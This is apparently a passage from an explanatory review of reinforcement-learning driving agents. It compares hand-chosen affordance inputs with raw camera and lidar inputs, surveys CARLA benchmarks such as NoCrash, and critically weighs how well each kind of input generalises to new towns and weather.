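# Affordances or raw sensors: what reinforcement-learning driving agents perceive, and how well they handle new roads

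## What a driving agent observes and what counts as a new situation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers who apply it to driving work mostly in simulators, where a crash harms no one. They have to decide what the agent receives as input. Some supply a short list of hand-chosen quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead and whether the traffic light is red. Others supply the raw output of cameras and laser scanners and leave the agent's neural network to extract what matters. The choice affects how quickly an agent learns. It may also affect how well the agent drives on roads, in traffic and in weather that were absent from its training, though researchers disagree about this.

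### Driving as a reinforcement learning problem

Driving is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world has a *state*, a complete description of everything that affects what happens next. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, builds the state from the position, velocity and heading of every vehicle. The agent then chooses an *action*. In *CARLA*, the open-source simulator presented by Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), an action is three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. Other set-ups let the agent choose a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and leave the steering and pedals to a conventional controller.

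After each action the simulator computes the next state and a *reward*. *Driver Dojo* (Rietsch, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of randomised driving tests, gives 10 points for reaching the destination, 5 for each intermediate goal and minus 10 for crashing or leaving the road or route. At every other step the reward is the car's speed as a fraction of the maximum. Without the speed reward, the agent would get no reward for long stretches of driving, and early in training it would rarely reach a goal by chance.

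A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent receives to what it does. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rietsch and colleagues use a γ of 0.99 and time steps of 0.2 seconds, so a crash ten seconds from now counts about 60 per cent as much as one happening now.

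Drivers never see the full state. A parked van can hide a child behind it, and a single photograph shows where the other cars are but not how fast they are moving. A driving agent likewise receives an *observation*, a partial view of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. Researchers compensate in simple ways, such as giving the agent several successive frames. The choice of what to record can also make the state partially observable. A list that describes only the car ahead omits a cyclist alongside, even if every number on the list is exact.

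### Affordances in psychology and in driving research

Researchers call the hand-chosen quantities *affordances*, a word from the psychology of perception. James J. Gibson coined the noun in *The Theory of Affordances* to mean what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat, level, rigid, knee-high surface affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult, so the same ledge can be a seat for one and not for the other. Gibson argued that people ordinarily notice what things afford before they notice shape, colour or texture. They can also misperceive what something affords, as when someone walks into a closed glass door.

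*Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (2026) recounts that Gibson was already thinking about cars in 1938, when he and Crooks described a driver's "field of safe travel", the possible paths that the car could take unimpeded. The only number they attached to it was the ratio of the field's depth to the car's minimum stopping distance. *Affordance as general value function* (2020) describes a related finding by Lee in 1976, that a pattern in what the driver sees corresponds to the time left before a collision and can guide braking.

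The term entered machine-learning work on driving with Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, and its meaning narrowed there. Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018), in *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, define affordances as "attributes of the environment which limit the space of allowed actions". Their list for city driving has six entries:

- whether an obstacle ahead calls for an emergency stop
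- whether a traffic light is red
- the speed sign, if there is one (30, 60 or 90 km/h)
- the distance to the vehicle ahead, up to 50 metres
- the car's angle to the road
- its distance from the centreline, up to 2 metres either way

Sauer's list keeps Gibson's principle of selecting quantities that affect what the car can do, but mostly drops their relation to the body. Gibson held that an affordance cannot be measured as physicists measure things, because it exists only relative to a particular animal, whereas the entries on Sauer's list are plain metres, radians and yes-or-no values. A gap of twenty metres is ample at walking pace, but a car at 100 km/h covers it in well under a second. The 1938 ratio accounts for that difference, while an agent that receives the distance and its own speed has to learn it.

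### From six numbers to raw pixels

Several kinds of input fall between an affordance list and a camera image, and the closest to affordances is a list of objects. In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), the agent receives 26 numbers covering its own car and its six nearest neighbours within 200 metres. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses the relative position, velocity and heading of each surrounding vehicle, plus the next few points along the planned route. Such a list shows where the other vehicles are, but the agent must work out which of them matter.

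A bird's-eye view presents the same information in a picture of the scene from above. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), this picture measures 224 by 224 pixels, and the agent also receives its speed, its current controls and about 30 metres of route. A picture needs no fixed number of slots for other cars, and it shows the shape of the road. Object lists and bird's-eye pictures are both forms of *structured state*, which contains more information than affordances, though a designer still decides how to organise it.

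A segmented image keeps the driver's point of view but replaces each pixel's colour with a category. CARLA originally had twelve categories, including road, lane marking, vehicle and pedestrian. Segmentation removes lighting and texture but keeps perspective, and objects can still hide one another.

*Raw-sensor perception* is at the far end of the range. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) crop and shrink each camera frame to 200 by 88 pixels, which leaves 52,800 colour values. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures distances directly as a cloud of points but cannot show whether a traffic light is red. An *encoder*, the part of the network that turns sensor data into features, has to extract from these inputs roughly the information that Sauer and colleagues represented with six numbers.

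Discussions of affordances often confuse how condensed an input is with where it comes from. An *oracle affordance* comes from the simulator's true state and contains no error. A *predicted affordance* comes from a network that looks at sensor data and can be wrong. Sauer and colleagues' driving system uses predicted affordances. Less condensed inputs can also come from either source. *DriveVLM-RL* takes its bird's-eye picture from CARLA's ground truth, while other systems compute a bird's-eye representation from several cameras. Similarly, CARLA can supply a perfect segmented image, or a network can estimate one.

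An experiment that compares oracle affordances with camera images therefore changes two things at once. If the affordance agent wins, the reason may be that six numbers are easier to learn from, or that the agent did not have to extract them from images. Results from Dosovitskiy and colleagues show how much perception can matter. One of their systems passed a network's estimates of lanes and obstacles to hand-written driving rules. On straight, empty streets, it reached the goal in 98 per cent of attempts under training conditions but in only 50 per cent in a new town with new weather. A network that copied human drivers directly from images fell only from 95 to 80 per cent. They traced the first system's larger drop to its perception stage, since the whole system worked when that stage found a drivable path and failed completely when it did not.

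### Five kinds of new situation

"Generalisation" can mean several things. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes them using the idea of a *context*, which is whatever stays fixed during one drive but can differ between drives. A *zero-shot* test puts the agent in unfamiliar contexts without further training. In the survey's driving example, a new location changes the states in which the car starts, new weather changes the sensor readings that a given state produces, and a new road surface changes how the car responds to its controls. Five kinds of novelty matter most for the choice of inputs.

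*New road layout* means junctions, curves and lane arrangements that the agent has not driven. Driver Dojo generates these at random, varying the number of roads that meet, their angles and their curvature. A new layout affects every kind of input, because even exact affordances take on unfamiliar sequences of values.

*New traffic behaviour* means that the other drivers behave differently on the same road. Rietsch and colleagues sample values for 34 parameters for these drivers, including how readily they change lanes and how likely they are to overlook another car at a junction.

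*New appearance* covers weather, time of day and the look of a different city. Its effect on the input depends almost entirely on where the input comes from. An oracle affordance, such as a distance of twenty metres, stays the same in rain, but a camera image changes throughout, and an affordance predicted from that image may become wrong.

*New kinds of object or event* are harder to classify, because the designer of an affordance list must have anticipated them. Sauer and colleagues defined their emergency-stop signal for cars and pedestrians, the only obstacles that their version of CARLA put on the road. The designer would have to decide whether a deer or a stack of hay bales should trigger the signal before anyone could test whether the vision system responds to them correctly.

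*The move from simulator to real road* changes the images, the car's physical response and the mix of situations all at once. It also removes the oracle, which gives the agent exact values from the simulator, such as the true distance to the car ahead. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still lists discrepancies between real and simulated data among the factors that severely limit generalisation.

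Tests seldom separate one kind of change from another. The two original CARLA towns differ in their street plans, but also in their textures and buildings, and *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) notes the difference in visual style. A poor score in the second town could come from the new layout or the new appearance. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) address this by pairing routes. The two routes in each of their 100 pairs have the same location and traffic but differ in one element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a car parked at an odd angle. They built the test because the usual CARLA benchmarks reuse training scenarios, so a good score can reflect memory. Across seven recent driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower, in relative terms, on the altered routes than on the unaltered ones.

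### CARLA, the generalisation gap and NoCrash

CARLA runs on a commercial game engine and provides closed-loop tests, in which the agent's actions change what it sees next. The 2017 release had two towns. Town 1, with 2.9 km of road, was for training, and Town 2, with 1.4 km, was for testing. Users could choose among 18 combinations of weather and light. The simulator also provides the exact position of every car and pedestrian and the state of every traffic light, so researchers can give an agent any of the inputs described above.

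The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in training conditions and its performance in test conditions:

gap = R(training) − R(test)

Here R is the expected return, though driving studies usually use the percentage of drives completed instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' reinforcement learning agent, which drove from images, completed 89 per cent of straight drives in Town 1 and 74 per cent in Town 2, a gap of 15 points. On longer routes with turns it completed 14 and 3 per cent, a gap of 11 points. By this measure the agent generalised better on the longer routes, even though its success rate there fell by nearly four-fifths and it almost never reached its destination in Town 2. An agent that acts at random would also have a gap of about zero. For this reason the survey of zero-shot generalisation recommends judging agents first by test performance, with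 the gap as a supplement.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also found that the two systems they compared with reinforcement learning handled new weather better than a new town, and suggested this was because training had included four kinds of weather but only one town. The reinforcement learning agent coped badly with both. On routes with one turn, its success rate dropped from 34 per cent to 16 per cent in new weather and to 12 per cent in the new town.

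Their test had a loophole: a car could hit something, carry on and still count as successful. Codevilla and colleagues closed it in 2019 with *NoCrash*, in which any collision above a set force ends the drive as a failure. NoCrash has three levels of traffic (empty, regular and dense) with 25 drives at each, on the same routes. Agents train in Town 1 in four kinds of weather. They then face four conditions, which combine the familiar or the new town with familiar or new weather. The best of the first entrants, a network that imitated an expert driver from camera images, produced these success rates:

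| Traffic | Town 1, familiar weather | Town 2, new weather | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97% | 90% | 7 |
| Regular | 83% | 56% | 27 |
| Dense | 42% | 24% | 18 |

The fall from 97 to 42 per cent in Town 1 is mostly due to greater difficulty, since the training data already contained plenty of traffic. Only the differences along each row measure generalisation.

NoCrash results need to be read with caution. Running a red light does not end a drive, and this same network crossed 47 per cent of lights on red in the empty training town. Codevilla and colleagues also found that changing only the random seed in training could shift success rates by up to 42 per cent in traffic, so small differences between two agents mean little. The test still became a common benchmark. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) used it to compare agents that received affordances,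 image features or both. CARLA has also grown. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses six of its towns, and *Fail2Drive* uses a map of 100 square kilometres.

### The question as Driver Dojo posed it

Driver Dojo lets researchers swap one input for another within the same driving task. In 2022, Rietsch and colleagues explained that this was useful because affordances ease learning by condensing the road situation into a compact set of meaningful features, while learning features from reward on raw sensor data "could be an important angle for solving the generalization problem". For the latter, they cited the success of convolutional neural networks, the standard type for images, at learning expressive features in other fields.

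The two claims are compatible, because an input can make training quick and still leave the agent unable to cope somewhere new. The claim about ease of learning is fairly definite, but the claim about generalisation is a conjecture by analogy and does not specify a kind of novelty. Driver Dojo's own tests draw new roads and drivers from the same random generators as the training ones. An agent could do well on these tests and fail in heavy rain, or the reverse.

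## The case for hand-designed affordances

The argument for affordances is older than their use in reinforcement learning. Chenyi Chen and colleagues made it in 2015 in *DeepDriving*, which proposed *direct perception* as an alternative to the two approaches to camera-based driving that were then common. In direct perception, a network estimates a handful of quantities from the image and a simple controller acts on them. This falls between *mediated perception*, which recognises lanes, signs, cars and pedestrians and assembles them into a model of the scene before deciding anything, and *behaviour reflex*, which maps an image straight to a steering angle.

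### Why a few numbers might be enough

The argument against mediated perception starts with the fact that a driver controls only direction and speed, and most of what a camera records is irrelevant to both. A system that finds a car, draws a box around it and converts the box into a distance takes several steps to get one number, and each step adds its own errors. A network could estimate the distance directly.

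A driving agent with few controls may still need a long description of the road. Whether to brake is a yes-or-no decision, but it can depend on a ball that has just rolled out between two parked cars. A designer can keep the list short by adding a yes-or-no entry for hazards, but then the perception network has to determine what counts as a hazard. The argument from few controls to a short description therefore also assumes that the chosen quantities cover what matters on the roads in question. Chenyi Chen and colleagues called their list "compact yet complete" and designed it for multi-lane highways, where this assumption is easiest to believe.

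DeepDriving raised three objections to behaviour reflex. Human drivers behind a slow car may follow it, pass on the left or pass on the right, so a network that copies them receives contradictory labels for nearly identical images. A steering angle is also too low-level, because overtaking appears only as a series of small turns in one direction and then the other. Finally, a single steering angle is a weak label, because the network would have to work out from it which of the 176,400 colour values in a 280 by 210 pixel image mattered. An affordance network gets a separate label for each quantity, and each label corresponds to something visible in the image.

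The objection about contradictory drivers does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the agent copies nobody. The problem of weak labels gets worse, because a reward is also a single number and may arrive long after the action that earned it. In *MTA-RL*, Guangli Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore object that reinforcement learning on raw sensor data needs too much experience, and add that its failures are hard to interpret. With a short list of affordances, an engineer can compare each entry with the truth and find the wrong one. Sauer and colleagues make the same point about imitation learning, where a network that outputs only a throttle value has mixed speed limits, red lights, cars and pedestrians into one signal.

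### DeepDriving: thirteen indicators

Chenyi Chen and colleagues worked in TORCS, an open-source racing game. Their network estimates 13 indicators from each image:

- the angle between the car and the road, which is always active
- seven indicators for a car inside a lane: the distances to four lane markings (both edges of its own lane and the far edges of its neighbours) and to the car ahead in each of the three lanes
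- five indicators for a car that is straddling a marking: the distances to three markings and to the car ahead in the lane on either side

The list needs two coordinate systems because the distance to the left edge of the car's lane would otherwise jump between almost zero and a full lane's width as the car crosses a lane line. The second system's indicators describe the crossing without that jump, and both sets are active in a narrow overlap so that control passes smoothly between them. Indicators that do not apply, such as those for a left lane on a road without one, switch to an inactive value.

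To collect training data, a person drove for 12 hours on seven tracks while the game recorded 484,815 screenshots, each with the true value of every indicator. The researchers used more than 30 asphalt textures for the roads and 22 car models for the traffic. The driver sometimes left the road or hit other cars on purpose, so that the network would also be trained on images from those positions.

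A hand-written controller does the rest. It steers by the formula

steering = C × (angle − offset / road width)

where C is a tuning constant and the offset is the distance from the centre of the lane. Take a car half a metre off centre on a road 4 metres wide, already pointing back towards the centre by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. The formula gives C × (0.05 − 0.5/4) = −0.075C. The offset term is the larger, so the car turns further towards the centre. At 0.2 metres from the centre and the same angle, the two terms cancel. Any closer, the sign flips and the car straightens out. To change lanes, the controller measures the offset from the centre of the new lane, and the same formula takes the car across.

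Behind another car, the controller sets its speed by

speed = v_max × (1 − exp(−(c / v_max) × distance − d))

When the gap is long, the exponential is close to zero and the car can travel at v_max, the highest speed allowed. As the gap closes, the speed drops, most sharply at short range. The constants c and d need calibration. For example, if v_max is 72 km/h (20 metres per second), c is 1 per second and d is 0, the formula allows 68 km/h at 60 metres, 56 km/h at 30 metres and 28 km/h at 10 metres. Setting d to −0.2 instead stops the car 4 metres behind the one in front.

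Lane changes follow fixed rules. The car passes on the left if that lane is free, on the right if only that lane is free, and otherwise slows down. The camera faces forward, so it cannot show whether the car has cleared a vehicle it has just overtaken. The designers assumed that their car was always faster than the traffic and had it wait for a timer to run out before moving back.

The researchers tested the system on the game's other tracks and cars. They report that it drove without collisions, but as a general observation and not as a count. They measured the perception errors more carefully, on 8,639 images from three of the new tracks. For a car inside its lane, the estimated distances to the lane markings were off by 16 to 19 centimetres on average. The estimated distance to the car ahead was off by 4.7 metres, and estimates became noisy beyond 30 metres, where a car looks tiny in the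 small image. At 72 km/h, the top speed in these tests, a car covers 30 metres in 1.5 seconds.

Their comparison with networks that map images directly to steering is weaker evidence than it looks. One network, trained on about 60,000 images of empty track, followed the lane easily. Another, trained on about 80,000 images with traffic, drove erratically and often hit the car in front, even on the track where its training images came from. But this second network had about a sixth as many training images as the affordance network, and it had to learn when to overtake, while the affordance system used a hand-written rule. The researchers judged both steering networks by watching them drive. The experiment doesn't show how much of the second network's failure came from the missing affordances.

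Estimating the distance to cars directly was simpler than mediated perception but no more accurate overall when Chenyi Chen and colleagues compared the two on real photographs. They trained a new network on KITTI, a collection of recordings from European streets, to estimate the positions of nearby cars. Its average error was 6.30 metres, against 6.27 metres for a detector that first drew boxes around the cars. Excluding false alarms, the direct network was more accurate (4.67 against 5.33 metres), but it more often reported cars that did not exist.

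### Conditional Affordance Learning: junctions, lights and pedestrians

In 2018, Sauer and colleagues applied direct perception to city driving in CARLA, using the six affordances listed earlier. Unlike highway driving, city driving involves junctions, where the distance to the centreline has no single value because each exit has its own centreline. Their system therefore takes a command from a route planner (left, right or straight on), and the two affordances that describe the car's position on the road depend on that command. The network has a separate group of output nodes for each command and activates only the group for the current one. The researchers considered predicting the values for all three exits at once and letting the controller choose, but the network would then have had to estimate distances to lanes outside the camera's view.

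The simulator generates the labels automatically from true positions. Each label applies to a whole image, so a frame is marked as containing a relevant red light but not where the light is. The hazard label, for instance, is on whenever another car or a pedestrian is inside a rectangle 8.2 metres long and 4 metres wide in front of the car's front axle. Sauer and colleagues then mapped which pixels had most influence on each output. For one hazard stop, these were the pixels around a pedestrian's legs, and for another, the shadow of a pedestrian who had not yet come into the frame. A yes-or-no label had been enough to train the network to find the relevant pixels. This suggests that steering angles cause trouble as labels more because each angle combines many causes than because it is only one number.

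The hand-written controller has five states, in rising order of priority: cruising, following, over the speed limit, red light and hazard stop. It treats a light as red when the network's confidence exceeds 0.9, but brakes fully for a hazard at 0.7, since missing a hazard is worse than stopping for nothing. The steering rule again combines angle and offset, but divides the offset by the car's speed, so the same offset produces a gentler correction at higher speeds.

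The network was trained on about 240,000 images from Town 1. To include views from a car out of position, the researchers recorded with three cameras, one central and one 50 centimetres to each side, and randomly rotated each by up to 15 degrees. In a tenth of the training drives, they set the controller's reading of the gap ahead to zero, which caused rear-end collisions and added examples of hazards that the data would otherwise have lacked.

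For testing, they reused Dosovitskiy and colleagues' original benchmark and its systems. The imitation network in the table is one of those systems. It learned by copying human drivers and received the same turn commands. The table shows the percentage of drives completed in familiar weather.

| Task | Affordances, Town 1 | Imitation, Town 1 | Affordances, Town 2 | Imitation, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
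| Straight | 100 | 95 | 93 | 97 |
| One turn | 97 | 89 | 82 | 59 |
| Several turns | 92 | 86 | 70 | 40 |
| Several turns, with traffic | 83 | 83 | 64 | 38 |

The bottom row is the best evidence for affordances in this early work. The two systems did equally well in the town where they had trained, but in the new town the affordance system's completion rate fell by 19 points, to 64 per cent, while the other system's fell by 45, to 38 per cent. Sauer and colleagues describe this as an improvement of up to 68 per cent, which is the relative difference between those two rates. The affordance system also completed 64 per cent of these drives when both the town and the weather were new.

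A hand-chosen description does not guarantee this result. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' modular system, which used hand-written rules, fell on the same task from 77 per cent in Town 1 to 24 per cent in Town 2. The affordances also account for only part of the lead over imitation. Sauer and colleagues credit some of it to their network's use of successive frames, which cut the error in the estimated road angle by three-quarters, and some to a damping term in the steering.

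The system was safer than the others in some respects but not all. With traffic in the new town, it drove about 26 km for each pedestrian it hit, compared with 2.6 km for the best of the other systems. But it hit a fixed object, such as a railing, every 0.36 km, slightly more often than either the imitation network or the modular system. It also tended to climb the pavement on sharp right turns.

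The imitation network did better on straight drives in the new town. The researchers traced this to one kind of weather, in which trees cast shadows on the road. The shadows corrupted the estimated distance to the centreline, and the car drifted off the street. The researchers could identify the faulty number, which illustrates the claim that a short list of affordances is easy to inspect. But the controller had no other source for that number and acted on the wrong value.

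### MTA-RL: a learned policy in place of the rules

In both of these systems, a person wrote the rules that turn affordances into driving. A Carnegie Mellon group used reinforcement learning instead in 2021, and *MTA-RL*, from May 2026, is a current version of that approach. *MTA-RL* has two parts, which the researchers trained separately.

The perception network combines three forward-facing cameras with lidar. It joins the camera pictures into one wide image covering 132 degrees and arranges the lidar points on a top-down grid of 32 by 32 metres. A transformer, a type of network that can relate any part of one input to any part of another, merges the two. Nine small output networks then each predict one affordance:

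- three yes-or-no signals, for a red light, a stop sign and an imminent hazard
- the car's distance from the centreline and its angle to the road
- the distances to the vehicle ahead, the traffic light, the stop sign and the nearest pedestrian ahead

When Guangli Chen and colleagues removed the lidar measurements, the error in the predicted distance to the vehicle ahead rose fourteenfold, but red-light detection stayed above 99 per cent. They compared only the predictions and did not test how well the camera-only version drove.

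The policy receives twelve numbers: the nine affordances, the car's speed, its last steering command and its last throttle or brake command. With so few inputs, a small network is enough. Two million steps of training took about 13 hours on one consumer graphics card, although training the perception network had required eight data-centre processors. The policy trained among 60 other vehicles and only in Town 3, which has roundabouts and complex junctions.

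The researchers compared MTA-RL with three other reinforcement-learning agents that all see the scene from above. Roach, from Zhang, Liniger and colleagues' *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), receives bird's-eye images drawn from the simulator's true state. The agent in Li, Jia and colleagues' *Think2Drive* (2024) also receives true positions, as a stack of bird's-eye masks. The agent in *VLM-RL* (2024) receives a segmented bird's-eye image, its own speed and controls, and the next 15 points on its route.

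In each town, each agent drove ten fixed routes three times. A drive ended at the first collision or traffic violation, or when the car got stuck. The table gives the average share of the route that each agent covered in dense traffic, with 60 other vehicles.

| Town | MTA-RL | Roach | VLM-RL | Think2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 0.764 | 0.599 | 0.630 | 0.124 |
| Town 2 | 0.834 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.312 |
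| Town 3 | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.259 |

MTA-RL matched Roach in Town 3, where its policy trained, and was well ahead in Town 1. In dense traffic, the Town 1 scores varied considerably between repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.116 for MTA-RL and 0.144 for Roach, but the lead was clearer in lighter traffic. With 20 other vehicles, MTA-RL covered 0.929 of its routes in Town 1 and Roach covered 0.638. MTA-RL did this using estimated affordances, which contained errors, while Roach had exact information about every nearby car.

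MTA-RL did not lead on every measure. In dense traffic in Town 1, its collision rate was 23 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Roach. Roach's shorter drives gave it fewer chances to crash, but MTA-RL covered only about 1.4 times as much distance in total.

The agents differ in their rewards as well as their inputs. MTA-RL's reward includes a term that penalises late braking for lights, stop signs and pedestrians. Without this term, completion in Town 2 dropped from 0.834 to 0.744, slightly below Roach's 0.765, so the reward design could explain all of MTA-RL's advantage in that town.

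### How far the MTA-RL comparison reaches

Guangli Chen and colleagues call Towns 1 and 2 unseen and their results there zero-shot. This is true of the policy, but the perception network may have trained on streets from the test. Its training data was about 220,000 frames that CARLA's autopilot recorded in various towns and weather conditions, and Chen and colleagues do not list the towns. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that a policy trained to drive from twelve numbers in one town can use them in another, provided the numbers remain accurate. Sauer and colleagues' older experiment was a stricter test of driving in an unseen town, because they trained their perception network only on Town 1.

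It is also unclear which towns were new to the other agents. Zhang and colleagues originally trained Roach on six CARLA maps at once, and *VLM-RL* describes training in Town 2. Guangli Chen and colleagues do not state whether they retrained either agent in Town 3. If they used the original versions, Roach's weak result in Town 1 cannot be a failure to generalise.

Think2Drive's very low scores need a separate explanation. No official code was available, so Guangli Chen and colleagues rebuilt the agent from its published description. Their version covered between 12 and 34 per cent of its routes across all towns and traffic levels, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 98.6 per cent on the official routes of CARLA's second leaderboard. The rules for ending a drive partly explain the difference, because the leaderboard deducts points for a violation and lets the car continue. They probably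 don't explain all of it, because Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, also rebuilt Think2Drive and tested it under leaderboard scoring, where it completed 39 per cent of the distance and Roach completed 77 per cent. Since two independent teams have failed to reproduce the published performance, outperforming either team's version is weak evidence about affordances.

The accuracy of the perception network is hard to judge from the published figures. Guangli Chen and colleagues compare its errors with those of DeepDriving and Conditional Affordance Learning, but their numbers for these older systems are almost identical to the ones originally published. For the distance to the car ahead, they list an error of 4.749 for DeepDriving, and the original figure was 4.738 metres, measured on images from a racing game. If they carried the older figures over, they are comparing errors measured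 in different simulators and on different roads.

The test frames also came from the autopilot's recordings. An agent learning by trial and error gets into positions that a competent autopilot avoids, such as halfway across a lane marking at an odd angle, and errors measured on the autopilot's frames may understate the errors in those positions. In *Privileged to Predicted*, Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023) found that the bird's-eye networks they had trained on recorded data did not carry over to reinforcement learning, because the agent met a different mix of scenes. The deliberate crashes in DeepDriving's data and the shifted cameras in Conditional Affordance Learning were early attempts to prevent this mismatch.

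Guangli Chen and colleagues conclude that affordances improve generalisation over policies trained on "raw sensory inputs or unstructured state representations", but they did not test the part about raw sensors. The three agents they compare with MTA-RL all receive a hand-designed bird's-eye representation, and MTA-RL is the only agent in the comparison that uses cameras or lidar. *Raw2Drive* (2025) had already applied reinforcement learning to raw sensor data in CARLA, with help from a second model that receives the simulator's true state during training.

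## Why condensed inputs make reinforcement learning easier

*Raw2Drive* needed a second model because reinforcement learning on camera images alone is hard to get working. Researchers who favour raw sensors and those who favour affordances agree on this. The main difficulties are that the reward must train the encoder as well as the policy, much of what changes in an image is irrelevant to driving, stored images take up a lot of memory, and rendering and processing them slows every training step.

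### One signal for two jobs

In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) write an image-based agent's network as ψ(φ(x)), where the encoder φ processes the image x and the layers ψ use the result to choose an action. An agent that receives affordances has to learn only ψ.

Labels are a dependable way to train an encoder. If a label puts the car 0.4 metres left of the lane centre, it is correct however badly the car is driving. Reward gives a much less reliable target. In value-based reinforcement learning, the network estimates Q(x, a), the average return that follows action a when the image is x. Training moves this estimate towards

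r + γ max Q(x′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, x′ is the next image, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available at that point. Everything after r is the network's own estimate. Early in training these estimates are close to random, so the encoder learns from a target that is mostly noise. Early experience is also narrow. A car that crashes at the first bend collects thousands of images of the road up to that bend and none of the road beyond it.

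*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compares two small networks of the same type, trained on the same kind of images. One learned from reward. The other learned to reproduce the actions of a teacher policy that had access to the simulator's true state, so it had a target action at every step. The second network passed a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than the first. (The score is the percentage of drives completed, minus the percentages with a collision or a departure from the road.) The simulator draws cars as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips, with no weather or textures, so the reward-trained network had little irrelevant detail to ignore. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the training signal. The ratio leaves out the teacher's training, which took 25 billion steps of reinforcement learning. But the teacher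 learned from lists of nearby vehicles and lanes, so each of its steps took little compute.

### Learning what to ignore

An agent trained by reward on camera images has to discover which pixel changes matter. A traffic light changes a few pixels but determines whether the car should stop, while rain, shadows and shopfronts change thousands without affecting what a driver should do. The agent can also learn accidental associations, such as one between a particular building and a crash that happened nearby.

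A larger network can make this worse. Sokar and Castro trained agents to play Atari games from the screen and mapped the regions that most influenced the agents' decisions. In the larger networks, these were often irrelevant parts of the background.

Whether the background matters depends on the task. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for a PlayStation racing game. On straights, its actions depended heavily on treelines and the skyline, which show where the car is on the circuit and when the next turn is coming. These landmarks were reliable because the agent raced on the circuits where it had trained, but on an unfamiliar circuit they could be useless or misleading.

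The designer of an affordance list decides in advance what is relevant to driving and leaves out things like trees. *Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to divide its encoding of the surroundings into parts that are relevant to the car and parts that are not. The network learns this division from annotated trajectories, which supply the targets for which regions count as relevant during training, and not from reward alone.

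### Why the number of pixels exaggerates the problem

Learning from images is easier than their size suggests. Even a small camera frame has 52,800 colour values, nearly nine thousand times as many as a list of six affordances. But when a car is alone on a road at noon, three numbers determine all of those values: how far along the road the car is, how far to one side it is, and which way it points. Each additional car adds a few more numbers for its position, heading and appearance, and the weather and the height of the sun add some too. The images that a car can record are therefore a tiny fraction of all possible images, most of which would look like static.

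Lee and colleagues shrank each of the racing agent's frames from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 64 by 64, discarding 99.8 per cent of the pixel values, and the agent still outperformed a human champion.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, measured how much variation a driving policy uses. Their policy receives lists of road elements and nearby vehicles, and condenses each list into 64 numbers. The researchers then applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the directions along which a set of data varies most. It gives each direction a singular value σ, and the share of the variation in the first k directions is usually computed as

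(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₆₄²)

Nine of the 64 directions held 80 per cent of the variation in the road features, and 13 held the same share in the features describing other vehicles. This result shows that a policy needs few quantities, but not that they are easy to extract from images, because the features come from the simulator's state.

Extracting the relevant quantities from an image is hard partly because the quantities that change the most pixels are often not the ones that matter. A cloud passing over the sun changes every pixel, while a traffic light turning red changes perhaps only a few dozen. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) gives this as the reason for not using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder could lose the colour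 of a traffic light and still reproduce almost the whole image correctly.

### Memory for past experience

Many reinforcement learning methods keep a *replay memory*, a store of past steps that they reuse many times during training. A common size is a million steps. Toromanoff and colleagues put the memory needed at about 6 GB for the small greyscale images that were standard in Atari research, and 210 GB for the images they wanted to use. The factor of 35 follows from the image sizes:

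- 84 × 84 = 7,056 values per greyscale frame
- 288 × 288 × 3 = 248,832 values per colour frame

At one byte per value, a million frames take roughly 7 GB and 249 GB, slightly more than their rounded figures. A million copies of the twelve numbers that the MTA-RL policy receives would take about 48 MB at four bytes per number.

Shrinking the images reduces the memory they need, and it works for racing. At 64 by 64 pixels, the images for the five million steps in Lee and colleagues' replay memory take up about 61 GB. In city driving, however, the agent must also see traffic lights, which in America hang on the far side of the junction. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the state of these lights was not visible at 84 by 84 pixels. Of the sizes they tested, 288 by 288 was the smallest at which a network trained on labels could classify the lights accurately.

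Memory use is a problem only for algorithms that keep a large store of old images to learn from. Proximal policy optimisation, which the Carnegie Mellon group used for its affordance agents, learns from fresh experience instead.

### The cost of each step

Training time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the time for one step:

time = N × (simulate traffic + draw the camera view + run and update the network)

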